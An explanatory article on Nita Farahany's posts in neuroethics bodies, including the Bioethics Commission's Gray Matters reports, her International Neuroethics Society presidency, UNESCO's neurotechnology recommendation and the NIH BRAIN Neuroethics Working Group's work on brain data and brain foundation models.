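# Nita Farahany's roles in neuroethics bodies, including the International Neuroethics Society

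## Neuroethics, its institutions and the posts Farahany held

Nita Farahany is a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who works on neuroethics, the study of the ethical, legal and social questions that brain science and its uses raise. Since 2010 she has served on a commission that advised President Obama, been president of the International Neuroethics Society and co-chaired a group that advises a large US brain research programme on ethics. Committees wrote most of what these bodies published, so a report that lists her as a member is weak evidence of her own views and weaker evidence that she wrote any particular line.

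Suppose surgeons record from electrodes inside an epilepsy patient's skull to find where the seizures begin. Other researchers, and perhaps a company, would like to reuse the recordings. Who may do so, and did the patient agree to that by agreeing to the surgery? Or suppose a defence lawyer in a murder trial uses a brain scan to argue that the client could not have formed the intent to kill. Should the jury see the scan? If so, what can a scan taken months after the killing show about the client's state of mind at the time?

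Some writers use the word "neuroethics" more broadly. *Real Neurolaw in the Netherlands*, a paper on Dutch criminal law, divides the field into the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of ethics, which uses brain scans and similar tools to study moral psychology. Farahany's committee work belongs to the ethics of neuroscience.

### Where each kind of body gets its influence

The International Neuroethics Society (INS), founded in 2006, is a membership society for people who work in the field. It has no grants to withhold or rules to enforce, so its influence comes from its meetings and from whatever standing its officers have elsewhere.

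Influence of that sort produces few policy documents. For *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*, Cabrera, Evereteze and colleagues (2025) searched the websites of 25 organisations, including the INS, for American policies on neurotechnology from 2013 to April 2024. They kept eight documents, five from government advisory bodies and none from the INS. The search terms were narrow (*neurotechnology* with *policy* and *guidance*), so the team may well have missed documents, and a society can be influential without writing policy.

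The Neuroethics Working Group is a federal advisory group of outside experts. It advises the BRAIN Initiative, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) research programme announced in 2013 that funds new tools for recording, mapping and altering brain activity. According to the initiative, the group's duties include suggesting research questions for funding calls and giving ethics consultations on selected projects. NIH can ignore the advice, but when it follows it, scientists who want grants have a reason to pay attention.

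The Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, set up in 2011 by the MacArthur Foundation, a private American philanthropy, paid for studies by scientists and legal scholars. Such a network gains influence when courts or committees use the results.

A presidential commission writes reports to the president and has no grants to give. In *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, Capron (2017) compares the federal bioethics bodies since 1974, and he is a veteran of one of them. He concludes that such a commission's only real power is persuasion, and that it persuades better when its members agree.

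### Farahany's training and posts

Farahany has a first degree in genetics, cell and developmental biology from Dartmouth College, a master's degree in biology from Harvard, and a law degree and a doctorate in philosophy, both from Duke.

Most of the dates below come from two biographies titled *Nita Farahany*, one from the International Neuroethics Society and the other from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). The NACD profile dates from about 2022 and lists current posts without start dates.

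| Body | Dates | Farahany's status |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2010–2017 | Member, appointed by President Obama |
| International Neuroethics Society | 2012–2022 | Board member |
| International Neuroethics Society | 2019–2021 | President |
| Neuroethics Working Group, NIH BRAIN Initiative | Before August 2022 | Member, under the group's earlier name, the Neuroethics Division |
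| Neuroethics Working Group, NIH BRAIN Initiative | Since August 2022 | Co-chair |
| National advisory council of the NIH institute for neurological disorders and stroke | In post about 2022 | Appointed member |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | In post about 2022 | Adviser on ethical, legal and social implications |
| Forum on Neuroscience and Nervous System Disorders, National Academies | In post about 2022 | Appointed member |
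| MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience | After 2011 | Attendee and speaker at meetings; not on the network's lists of members |

The MacArthur row refers to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, which listed Farahany as a speaker at an event. Speaking there did not make her a member of the network. The table omits journals, but two are relevant to neuroethics. Farahany co-founded and co-edits the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, and she has sat on the editorial board of the *American Journal of Bioethics (Neuroscience)*. Her role in a UNESCO expert group on neurotechnology came later.

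Both biographies list Farahany as serving on the presidential commission (first row) until 2017, but Capron reports that it held its last meeting at the end of August 2016 and closed. The most likely explanation is that her appointment outlasted the commission's work, since commissioners could stay on after their terms expired until the president named a successor.

### The Bioethics Commission

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13521* (2009) created the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (the Bioethics Commission) inside the Department of Health and Human Services. The president could appoint up to 13 members from science, medicine, law, philosophy, theology and other fields. They served renewable two-year terms and received only travel expenses. The commission could hold hearings, do its own research and recommend new laws or regulations, but it could not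 decide whether individual research projects went ahead.

The order lists "the application of neuro- and robotic sciences" among the technologies the commission might examine, and it gave the chair control of the agenda and of the commission's work. Amy Gutmann, then president of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the commission throughout, with James Wagner, then president of Emory University, as vice chair. Farahany was one of the other eleven members.

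Obama's order gave the commission less leverage than the President's Commission of 1980–1983 had. It required agencies to supply information and assistance, but not to respond to recommendations. Capron explains that when the earlier commission made a recommendation to a federal agency, the agency had 60 days to publish it for public comment, then a further 180 days to act on it or say why not. Even this requirement was hard to enforce, because only Congress could punish an agency that missed the deadline, and nobody was left to press for a response once the commission had dissolved.

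When Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, he asked the commission to identify "a set of core ethical standards" to guide neuroscience research and to help with dilemmas that its findings might create once people applied them. The assignment therefore covered the use of neuroscience in clinics, workplaces and courts as well as laboratory research. The commission discussed the subject at public meetings in August and December 2013 and February 2014, and responded in two volumes titled *Gray Matters*, which were among the ten reports it published between 2010 and 2016.

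### *Gray Matters*, volume 1: ethics inside the research

The first volume came out in May 2014 and deals with how scientists do research. It makes four recommendations, which the Society for Neuroscience's *Presidential Commission Releases Study of Bioethical Issues Related to BRAIN Initiative* (2014) describes as meant for institutions and individuals in neuroscience, including government agencies and other funders:

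- build ethics into research early and explicitly, and keep it there throughout;
- evaluate the existing and new ways of doing this;
- teach ethics together with science at every level of education;
- include ethical perspectives explicitly on advisory and review bodies.

The volume centers on "integration." Ordinarily, a team designs a study and then sends it to a review board, which approves it or asks for changes. By then the team has already chosen the question, the patients and the device. The commission wanted ethical thinking to start sooner. Riley and Emery (2015), in *Integrating Ethics into Science Education and Research*, describe a process that runs from forming a hypothesis to evaluating the results. *A comparative review on neuroethical issues in neuroscientific and neuroethical journals* treats integration as a joint process in which "scientists and ethicists engage with each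 other" about what the research means for society.

Cabrera and colleagues list the four examples that the volume works through: brain imaging and privacy; dementia and changes in personality and preference; cognitive enhancement and justice; and research on deep brain stimulation, in light of the history of psychosurgery. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen region of the brain, and the treatment may alter a patient's mood or character along with the symptoms. The patient may like the change when the family does not, so it is much better to settle whose judgment counts before the operation. A review board that sees only a consent form may never raise the question.

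The second recommendation, on evaluation, reads like an admission that nobody yet knew which methods of integration worked. That seems fair, because an ethicist who attends lab meetings might change a study's design or have no effect on it, and a funder can't tell which without evaluation.

### *Gray Matters*, volume 2: consent, enhancement and the courts

In June 2014 the commission held its 17th meeting, at Emory, to prepare for the second volume. Emory University (2014) reports a long debate over people with a weakened capacity to consent, such as patients with Alzheimer's disease or a brain injury. The questions included whether a relative should be able to enrol them in a trial, and whether consent given in the early stages still holds once the brain has changed. One suggestion was an advance directive for clinical trials, like the ones people sign for organ donation. David Wright, an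 emergency physician at Emory, described a trial of progesterone for traumatic brain injury in which the critically ill patients could not consent at all. A federal rule allows emergency research without consent in such cases, and Wright spoke of the need to educate the community about it.

Volume 2 followed in March 2015 and made 14 recommendations on cognitive enhancement, capacity to consent, and neuroscience in the legal system. On consent, Cabrera and colleagues single out the demand for clear law on when researchers may include people with impaired decision-making. Federal agencies had offered only old, non-binding guidance on this question.

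The commission asked for better teaching materials on neuroscience for judges and lawyers, and for research on how the legal system uses it. It also wanted neuroscientists to take part in legal decisions and policy-making. It did not propose excluding brain scans from criminal trials or admitting them more freely. It told everyone involved to avoid hype, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Bioethics Commission Chaired by Penn’s Gutmann Focuses on Critical Neuroscience Issues* presents the whole volume as a caution against hyperbole and misinformation.

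The legal part of the report drew on work funded by others. The MacArthur Foundation counted 16 works by members of its research network among the report's citations, as well as a consensus statement by members on neuroscience in criminal justice. The foundation has an obvious interest in that count, but the citations are a fair example of how a private network's studies reach a president.

### What Farahany is on record as doing

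In *Nita Farahany*, an interview for the bioethics news site BioEdge soon after volume 2 appeared, Symons introduces Farahany as one of the report's authors, which is true in the same sense for every commissioner. Symons does not credit Farahany with any particular chapter or recommendation. We can only guess that Farahany, as a law professor, worked on the legal material.

The interview is better evidence of what Farahany thought. Asked about the murder trial and the scan, Farahany said that an image or a psychological test from after the crime cannot reveal the defendant's mental state at the time. They added that many imaging studies have few participants, mostly undergraduates, and that a difference between groups may explain very little about one defendant's actions. Farahany did not accept that courts "overuse" neuroscience, but objected that lawyers sometimes use it before it can explain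 much about the behaviour at issue.

Farahany also held that a developing brain does not by itself make adolescents less culpable, because culpability is a judgment for society that neuroscience can inform but cannot settle. According to *Real Neurolaw in the Netherlands*, Dutch lawmakers essentially justified a new adolescent criminal law, in force since 2014, with neuroscientific studies.

Much of this rests on Farahany's own research rather than the commission's. BioEdge's *Judges should enrol in Neuroscience 101, says US bioethicist* covers a keynote lecture at a major neuroscience conference in which Farahany, then a commissioner, presented their study of some 1,500 court cases and criticised the use of flimsy evidence. Symons cites Farahany's finding that defendants used neuroscience to argue for less responsibility or a lighter sentence in over 5 percent of murder trials and 25 percent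 of death penalty trials. The lecture clearly overlaps with volume 2, especially on hype and the training of judges. Farahany may have shaped the text, the commission's deliberations may have shaped Farahany's answers, or people who study the subject may just tend to reach these views.

The idea most closely tied to Farahany's name is cognitive liberty, the term Farahany uses in their own work for a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experience.

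### What came of the reports

Neither volume of *Gray Matters* was binding. Cabrera and colleagues class both as "soft policy", along with every other federal document they found. The only enforceable text among their eight was a 2024 Colorado privacy law that covers neural data. Six of the eight documents include the theme of integrating ethics with research, but *Gray Matters* can't be the source of it in all six, because one of them, a study by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, dates from 2013, the year before volume 1.

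The commission's clearest link to a working institution came through another member, Christine Grady, who headed the bioethics department at the NIH Clinical Center. In July 2015 she and Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, presented the BRAIN Initiative's advisers with a plan for a standing neuroethics group. NIH set up the group, and Farahany later became its co-chair.

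## The International Neuroethics Society presidency and the UNESCO expert group

Hank Greely, who helped bring that plan to the BRAIN Initiative's advisers, was president of the INS immediately before Farahany. Greely's *President's Letter* (2018), a series of chatty messages to members that began in November 2017, explains much about how the society worked, but it stops ten months before Farahany took office. Meeting programmes and official statements cover Farahany's presidency, but they rarely show who had an idea or wrote a sentence.

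### How the society began and who runs it

The INS grew out of a meeting of 13 people at Asilomar, California, in May 2006. Until then, people interested in neuroethics met at occasional conferences and symposia and had no permanent organisation, according to the society's own history. Greely attended the meeting, as did the psychiatrist Steven Hyman, the cognitive neuroscientist Martha Farah and the philosopher Patricia Churchland. Farahany was not among the 13. The society added "International" to its name in February 2011.

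A board of 15 governs the society. Directors serve renewable three-year terms, and five seats come up each year. Ordinary members can suggest names, but a Nominating Committee picks the candidates and the sitting board makes the final choice, according to the International Neuroethics Society's *Board of Directors*. The board also chooses the president, who chairs it.

As of 2018, the full board met in person once a year and by phone or online about three more times. Between those meetings, an Executive Committee of the president and six directors held many of the board's powers and usually met every month. A rulebook that the board adopted in August 2017 set the president's term at two years and had the board elect the next president a year ahead. A president could serve only one term. Hyman, the first president, had held the post for six years.

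The society is small, with 310 members in November 2017 by Greely's count. Greely set a goal of 500 by the autumn 2019 meeting. Watkins's *International Neuroethics Society Membership Distribution 2020* uses staff data to map 300 members in 28 countries at the end of 2020, including 180 in the United States and 44 in Canada or the United Kingdom. The scale on Watkins's chart for 2016 to 2020 stops at 320, so membership evidently never got close to 500 in those years.

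### From board member to president

Farahany became a director of the International Neuroethics Society (INS) in 2012. By October 2018, she had served on the Executive Committee, the Nominating Committee and several Program Committees, and had chaired the Governance Committee. According to the INS's current *Governance Committee* page, that committee reviews the bylaws, looks at how well the board and other committees work, and oversees succession planning.

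In March 2018 Greely gave Farahany's committee three questions:

- How could ordinary members take a larger part in running the society, perhaps through more advisory ballots?
- Should there be a senior advisory board, so that founders could make room for newer people without leaving altogether?
- Could the society create a staff post for someone to direct volunteers or interns in substantive work on neuroethics?

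The model for the staff post was the executive director of the Bioethics Commission, on which Farahany had served. She may have suggested the post, but Greely attributed the ideas only to members of the board, and he had no strong views on any of them. He did not report the committee's recommendations in his later letters. The staff post seems not to have been created. Around the end of Farahany's presidency, the society listed an executive director, a communications director and two interns, one for meetings and one for communications.

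For the presidential election that autumn, the Nominating Committee, led by the physician and ethicist Joseph Fins, considered a wide range of people and sent the board two names, Farahany and Éric Racine. Racine was a bioethics researcher at the Montreal Clinical Research Institute and a long-standing member of the society. Both candidates made presentations to the board on a conference call. The directors discussed them and then held a blind vote by email. On 12 October 2018 Greely announced that Farahany had won, without giving a tally.

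Farahany was already a director and Racine was not, which probably helped her, although a blind vote makes it easier to vote against a colleague. Racine joined the board a year later and stayed until 2026.

As president-elect, Farahany moderated a panel on "brain surrogates" (laboratory models that use human brain tissue) at the November 2018 meeting in San Diego. A summary in the INS's *Annual Meeting 2018* (2018) credits Farahany with widening the discussion beyond organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) to include brain tissue studied outside the body and chimeras (animals with some human cells).

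One speaker, Giorgia Quadrato, described organoids that had developed light-sensitive cells and responded to light, though they lacked the anatomy to interpret it. Laurie Zoloth suggested that researchers might have a duty to anaesthetise such tissue until someone shows that anaesthesia is unnecessary. The panel had little concern about the models that existed then, but was more worried about what they could become.

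### The presidency, 2019–2021

Farahany took over from Greely at the Chicago meeting of 17–18 October 2019. The meeting's theme, "Mapping Neuroethics: An Expanded Vision", and its sessions were set before her term began. The sessions covered research ethics across different countries, attempts to alter prisoners' brains to reduce violence, and psychiatric surgery on patients who cannot consent.

Martha Farah won that year's Steven E. Hyman Award for service to neuroethics. According to the INS's *2019 Annual Meeting* (2019), the president, the immediate past president and the president-elect choose the winner, so Farahany must have been one of the three who picked Farah.

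A Program Committee of volunteers, rather than the president, organizes the annual meeting, which is the society's main product. The committee finds the topics and speakers and reviews the research that members submit.

The society had planned to meet in Washington, DC, on 22–23 October 2020. As the pandemic spread, it issued a statement of solidarity with patients and the people treating them. It later moved the whole meeting online for the first time. The INS's *Annual Meeting 2020* (2020) cites safety, financial insecurity and changing travel rules as the reasons. The organisers also gave researchers two more weeks to submit work and accepted posters until the end of August.

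The theme was "Our Digital Future: Building Networks Across Neuroscience, Technology and Ethics". The organisers argued that large technology companies and start-ups such as Neuralink had taken a dominant role in developing new brain technology. Sessions covered the governance of brain data outside medicine, AI that might make brain scans useful for psychiatric diagnosis, and police use of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) to detect memories. Another was about who looks after an experimental brain implant, and the patient who has it, once the trial ends.

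Much of the programme is close to Farahany's own research, but a 12-person committee that included Racine planned it, led by Adrian Carter, Nicole Martinez-Martin and Anna Wexler.

The INS's *2020 annual meeting program* (2020) lists Farahany and Ilina Singh, an Oxford professor and fellow director, as lead discussants for the opening session. They were to discuss how people in neuroethics could advance justice and equity, including on inequalities that the pandemic had exposed. The society did not record the session, so the programme shows what the subject was but not what Farahany said about it.

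The society's Emerging Issues Task Force, which was already active when Greely became president, organised a session on how to allocate scarce care during the pandemic among people with neurological and mental health conditions. After the meeting, the *American Journal of Bioethics (Neuroscience)* published 25 of the abstracts online. They described individual researchers' work, not the society's positions.

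A month before the meeting, on 18 September 2020, the society responded to the deaths of George Floyd, Rayshard Brooks and Breonna Taylor with a statement on racism, *Diversity & Inclusion*. The society promised to recruit people whose perspectives the field lacked, especially from Africa, Central and South America, and Southeast Asia, and announced a Diversity & Inclusion Task Force. The statement appears in the society's name, without Farahany's signature. It commits the INS to internal changes and sets no policy on neurotechnology.

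By Watkins's figures, the society had only one member in Africa (in Namibia), seven in South America and none in Southeast Asia at the end of 2020. Three months was far too short for recruitment to work, so these numbers are better treated as a baseline than as evidence that it failed.

*Engaging Social Justice*, by Martinez-Martin, Cabrera and Tim Brown, reports that the task force held listening sessions and ran webinars on scientific oppression in neurotechnology and on culturally aware neuroethics. Brown chaired the task force.

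In June 2021 the INS joined the BRAIN Initiative Alliance, a group of public and private partners that promotes and explains the work of the BRAIN Initiative. The alliance is separate from the group that advises NIH on neuroethics. In the alliance's *ABC and INS Join the BIA* (2021), Farahany said that membership would help the INS "further integrate ethical principles into neuroscience research" and would bring neuroethicists more recognition. The first aim repeats the main recommendation of *Gray Matters*, volume 1. The source is a sympathetic press announcement that does not show who negotiated the partnership or what came of it.

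The society met online again on 4–5 November 2021, under the theme "Social Justice at the Center: Shaping the Future of Neuroethics". The board kept the meeting online partly because it believed a meeting about social justice should be open to as many people as possible. Brown, Laura Cabrera and Martinez-Martin led the Program Committee.

Writing before the meeting, the three said the INS was devoting it to justice "under Nita Farahany's leadership". This connects Farahany with the theme, but organisers commonly credit a sitting president this way. The three made their own argument for the theme, which was that neuroscience and neuroethics had put cutting-edge technology first while work on the social causes of poor brain health languished. Only three years earlier, the society had called its annual meeting "Cutting Edge Neuroscience, Cutting Edge Neuroethics".

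The committee's members came from several parts of the world and found that terms such as race and marginalisation did not carry over neatly from one country to another. They decided to open the meeting with a discussion of what "social justice" meant.

Other sessions in the INS's *2021 annual meeting schedule* (2021) covered unequal access to mental health care, the use of brain science to predict crime among prisoners, and how media depict disability. One workshop compared human rights with other legal means of protecting mental privacy, which is close to Farahany's work on cognitive liberty. Duke Science & Society, which Farahany founded and directed, was among the sponsors.

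Farahany was scheduled to look back on their term and hand over the presidency to Fins at the business meeting, then present the Hyman Award to Churchland at the end of the conference. Farahany stayed on the board as immediate past president until 2022.

The society has since moved from online meetings to a mixture of online and in-person ones. In April 2026 it met with the Italian neuroethics society at Stanford, Lucca in Italy and Stellenbosch in South Africa, and online. The INS's *Building Bridges and Cultivating Community* (2026) explains that the society used several sites because many foreign scholars could not or would not travel to the United States, American members faced visa and funding problems, and regional sites cut carbon emissions.

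### UNESCO's expert group on neurotechnology

In November 2023 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, agreed to prepare a global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 experts to write the first draft (UNESCO, 2024), and they began work in Paris in April 2024. Farahany and the French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss co-chaired the group, according to a later UNESCO announcement reposted by CSSP JNU (2025), a science policy centre in Delhi. Marcello Ienca, who became president of the INS in 2026, was also a member. The group could also draw on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and civil society.

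Member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 5 November 2025 at their conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, and it took effect a week later. A UNESCO recommendation does not bind states as a treaty would, so governments can leave their laws unchanged. Azoulay acknowledged this when she called for "national legislation and concrete action", as quoted in Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. UNESCO has offered to help governments review their policies and plan reforms, as it did after its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. When the neurotechnology text passed, UNESCO was helping more than 80 countries write the AI principles into national law, though that figure does not show how many had changed their laws.

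## The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group

The Neuroethics Working Group advises a single funder, whereas UNESCO's experts wrote for governments. The group does not regulate anyone. In a factsheet for researchers, the NIH BRAIN Initiative calls neuroethics "not a policing mechanism" and presents it as a tool scientists can use.

The group first met in February 2016 and usually meets twice a year. The NIH BRAIN Initiative lists nine members, including the two co-chairs. Most are academics in law, medicine, neuroscience or bioethics, but one runs the Dana Foundation, a private funder, and another comes from the Neurotech Network.

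### How advice travels

Many of the group's questions come from NIH staff. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (Ramos, Grady and colleagues, 2019) describes an internal team that collects ethical questions from NIH-funded research and brings them to the group. Farahany is one of the paper's 14 authors. Group members can also suggest topics. At meetings, scientists explain the technology, ethicists or lawyers set out the problem, and members discuss it on a public videocast.

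A co-chair then reports to the Multi-Council Working Group, which includes advisers from ten NIH institutes and centres. John Ngai, the BRAIN Initiative's director, chairs that body and also speaks at the ethics group's meetings, so the group's advice can reach him directly. The internal team draws on the group's principles and workshops when NIH leaders choose which applications to fund and when staff oversee the grants. The group probably affects research most at these stages, though they are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

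Some of the group's questions lead to a workshop or a paper, which can take years. At a workshop in October 2017, participants discussed, among other things, what researchers owe to people with experimental brain implants after a trial ends. Those people may still need a new battery or a surgeon who knows the device. The group returned to the problem at a workshop in May 2022. By then, most people involved agreed that responsibility was shared, but not on who should do what. A paper followed in the journal *Neuron* in 2023. Farahany was not one of its five authors, who were Ngai, three other NIH officials and advisers, and Christine Grady, then a co-chair of the group.

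### The Guiding Principles

The group's best-known product is a set of eight Neuroethics Guiding Principles, which Farahany and ten co-authors, led by Greely, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in December 2018. The BRAIN Initiative gives the full list. In plain words, the principles ask researchers to:

1. put safety first;
2. expect special problems when a study may affect someone's ability to make decisions or control their own actions;
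3. keep brain data private and confidential;
4. watch for harmful uses of new tools;
5. take care when moving those tools into medicine or everyday life;
6. find out what worries the public about brain research, and respond;
7. encourage public education and discussion;
8. act justly and share the benefits.

The second principle would apply, for example, to a trial of a brain implant for severe depression. A patient may be well enough to consent in March and too ill to do so in May. Once the surgeons switch the device on, it may also change activity in the circuits the patient uses to decide whether to stay in the trial. A careful team might ask the patient beforehand which changes would make them want to stop, and repeat the consent discussion at intervals. But a patient who said in March that they would leave if their personality changed might want to stay after it has changed. The principle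 requires the team to prepare for this conflict, but the team would still have to decide which answer to follow.

Patients have worried about this too. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies® (BRAIN) Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2024), Ngai told the group about research on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients feared that brain stimulation would make them feel controlled, or that their emotions would not be their own.

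The principles can also conflict. Sharing brain recordings spreads the benefits of research (principle 8) but makes privacy harder to protect (principle 3). The group has spent much of its time since 2023 on that conflict.

### Human neural tissue

On 28 March 2018, before the principles came out, the BRAIN Initiative held a workshop on research with human neural tissue. About two dozen participants discussed brain organoids and tissue surgically removed from patients. Farahany and Greely moderated the session on responsible conduct.

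The summary from the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2018) distinguishes *moral status* from *moral considerability*. Something has moral status if it has interests of its own, so that people can wrong it. It has only moral considerability if people should treat it with care for other reasons. A diseased gallbladder has only moral considerability, since a hospital must dispose of it properly but can't wrong it. Participants discussed which category a brain organoid belongs in, and whether sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, would change its category.

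Researchers would struggle to tell whether an organoid in a dish had become sentient, because it has no ordinary senses, can't move and can't report anything. Nobody had a test for sentience, and one suggestion was to fund research on detecting it. But participants agreed that existing organoids were far too simple for sentience to be likely. Joshua Gordon, who co-led the initiative, closed by suggesting guidance for existing review bodies, for instance on consent from people who donate skin cells that a laboratory may turn into brain tissue.

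Four weeks later *Nature* published an article on the same subject by Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues. *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue* (2018) argues that giving up these models would itself be unethical, because brain disorders cause so much suffering and most treatments that work in animals fail in people. But the closer a model comes to a working human brain, the harder it is to justify using it in experiments. At the time, the largest organoids were about 4 millimetres across and had two to three million cells, while an adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

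The article is bolder than Gordon's closing remarks. Its authors did not want the research to stop, but they suggested that new committees could oversee it. They also asked whether an advanced brain model might one day need something like a guardian, as a child does in a custody case, and suggested that donors might want to rule out particular uses of their cells, such as putting them into animals.

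The working group helped to start the discussion, but it did not directly produce the article, whose proposals are those of its 17 authors. The article grew out of a May 2017 workshop at Farahany's science and society initiative at Duke, with limited support from the BRAIN Initiative. It mentions the NIH workshop only as a similar meeting. However, Greely (2018) writes that the Duke workshop "had its origin in some of the Division's work", using the group's earlier name. Four of the article's authors (Farahany, Greely, Grady and Steven Hyman) also co-wrote the Guiding Principles.

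### The 2019 roadmap dispute

A separate committee wrote the most contentious document of this period, a "Neuroethics Roadmap" for the second half of the BRAIN Initiative. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, assigned it to a subgroup of his advisory committee. The subgroup's ten-member roster does not include Farahany, though it does include three members of the Neuroethics Working Group (Grady, James Eberwine and Karen Rommelfanger).

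The subgroup released a draft in spring 2019. According to the UCSF Decision Lab's *NIH BRAIN Initiative Neuroethics Roadmap* (2019), the draft called for neuroethics to receive 5 percent of the initiative's annual funds, up from 1.8 percent, and for every grant application to include a neuroethics section. Winston Chiong, a member of the working group, led a seminar on the draft at the University of California, San Francisco, and the participants wrote a public comment on it.

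NIH had invested about $1.3 billion in the initiative through 2019. Neuroethics would get roughly $23 million at 1.8 percent of that, and $65 million at 5 percent. The main argument for the 5 percent target was the precedent of the Human Genome Project, which had to spend at least that share of its NIH budget on ethical, legal and social research. The counterargument is that a fixed share takes money from neuroscience whether or not there are enough good ethics projects to fund. Three of the subgroup's members disclosed that they held BRAIN neuroethics grants, so they worked in a field that stood to gain from the target.

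According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Goals of ACD BRAIN Initiative Working Group 2.0 and Neuroethics Subgroup*, the subgroup then presented its work to the director's advisory committee on 14 June, revised it after feedback, and won the committee's endorsement on 21 October. The final text, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *The BRAIN Initiative and Neuroethics* (2019), keeps the 5 percent figure but asks NIH to increase funding over time "with the aim of approaching" it. On integration, its executive summary says that the variety of BRAIN research makes universal policies difficult, and that some projects need less ethical input than others. Both points are good objections to a compulsory section in every application.

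Animal research was the other difficult subject. The roadmap acknowledges that animal models are extremely valuable and that the existing rules on their use are extensive, but says that some BRAIN-funded work may raise problems those rules don't cover, especially work on monkeys genetically altered to model human conditions. In one hypothetical case study, a professor edits marmosets' genes to make them more or less aggressive, then makes the change heritable, which raises the question of whether the colony should be allowed to continue for generations. The dilemma is much the same as with organoids, because a monkey that is a better model of human illness may also suffer in a more human way.

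The roadmap's main recommendation here is only that scientists and ethicists keep discussing the problem and that researchers share data from primate studies, which would probably reduce the number of animals they use. In a note at the front, the co-chairs, Eberwine and Jeffrey Kahn, call some of the topics controversial and say that individual members may not agree with everything in the text. Collins accepted the endorsed report, and NIH promised only to consider how to use it.

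### Farahany becomes co-chair

In 2020 Farahany and Khara Ramos, who worked on neuroethics at NIH, published an article in *AJOB Neuroscience* titled "Neuroethics: Fostering Collaborations to Enable Neuroscientific Discovery". As the title indicates, they present cooperation between ethicists and neuroscientists as a way to make discoveries possible. The NIH BRAIN Initiative cites the article in its factsheet and likewise says that ethicists can help a team design, interpret and apply its studies. Scientists are more likely to welcome ethicists in that role, but an adviser whose job is to enable research may find it harder to say that a study should not happen.

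At the meeting of 23 August 2022, Ngai thanked Greely for his service and welcomed Farahany as the new co-chair (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2022). Grady stayed on as the other co-chair. By August 2025, Amy McGuire, a bioethicist and lawyer at Baylor College of Medicine, had taken over Grady's post.

### From shared brain scans to brain foundation models

The group's questions about brain data have changed with the technology. At a two-day workshop in July 2023, participants considered whether brain data need different safeguards from other medical data, and whether some kinds are riskier to share than others.

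The group discussed the results that August. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies® (BRAIN) Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2023) summarises a talk by Saskia Hendriks, an NIH bioethicist, on why the risks are hard to judge. A scan that reveals little today may reveal a stigmatised illness once methods improve, and some scans may let others identify the person. Uncertainty about future misuse can lead researchers to withhold useful data or share it too freely.

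Better consent seemed to be a partial solution. McGuire, then a guest speaker, described a study in which genetics researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three consent models for data sharing. Participants preferred different options, but nearly all wanted a say. Grady described *dynamic consent*, an online system that lets participants keep receiving information and making choices after they join a study. It works only if someone maintains the system and stays in touch with participants.

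In August 2024 the working group considered two case studies, one on measuring psychiatric patients' behaviour in great detail and the other on training large AI models on brain data. Farahany asked what the group should do next, and members suggested a commentary, a code of conduct, clearer consent forms and an update of the Guiding Principles to cover AI.

The Neuroethics Working Group's May 2025 agenda set aside two and a half hours for digital brain twins (National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting*, 2025). These are computer models of one person's brain, on which doctors might test a treatment before giving it to the patient. Farahany reported on the AI and digital twin sessions at a joint meeting with the Multi-Council Working Group that August. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) and Neuroethics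 Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2025) also records Ngai's plans for a shared store of data from large BRAIN projects. In the discussion, members asked for accountability, so that ethics would move from conceptual frameworks into practice.

The meeting of 29 January 2026 dealt with brain foundation models, general-purpose AI models that developers pretrain on large sets of brain data and then adapt to particular tasks. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) describes one of them, BrainLM, which was trained on nearly 80,000 fMRI recordings, about 6,700 hours, from two large research collections, the UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project. The developers hid parts of the recordings and trained the model to fill them in. Researchers can then adapt it to predict a person's age, or traits and conditions such as neuroticism, anxiety and post-traumatic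 stress disorder.

Consent is difficult because the model has no single purpose, and nobody can list the tasks it will later be adapted for when a volunteer is scanned. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the group about a shift towards putting duties on those who hold the data, with enforceable standards for access and use, so that protection depends less on the volunteer's signed consent form.

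Removing names from the recordings may not protect privacy either. Josue Ortega Caro, who presented BrainLM, pointed to studies suggesting that users can reconstruct some of a language model's training data from the model. If the same is true of brain models, a developer who releases only the model could still expose part of somebody's scan.

Withdrawal may be the hardest problem of the three. In an ordinary study, a laboratory can delete the file of a volunteer who changes their mind. But BrainLM was trained on tens of thousands of such files, and deleting one does not change the trained model. The developers could retrain the model without that file, at some expense, but this would not affect copies that other people had already adapted. Members considered when people might be able to remove their data from a trained model but did not settle on a method.

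All of these protections have a scientific drawback because they limit the data available to train BrainLM, which improves as its training set grows. One of the members' ideas for reducing bias, building separate models for particular groups of patients or individual hospitals, has the same drawback. Such a model might fit its patients better, but it would be trained on far fewer recordings.

Farahany and McGuire led the closing discussion on next steps. Members agreed that the models need strong data governance. Their proposals included a *data fiduciary* (a trustee obliged to act in the interests of the people whose data it holds), consultation with communities and developers, and a publication to inform policy. The work was still at the proposal stage 17 months after members had suggested a commentary and a code of conduct on AI.

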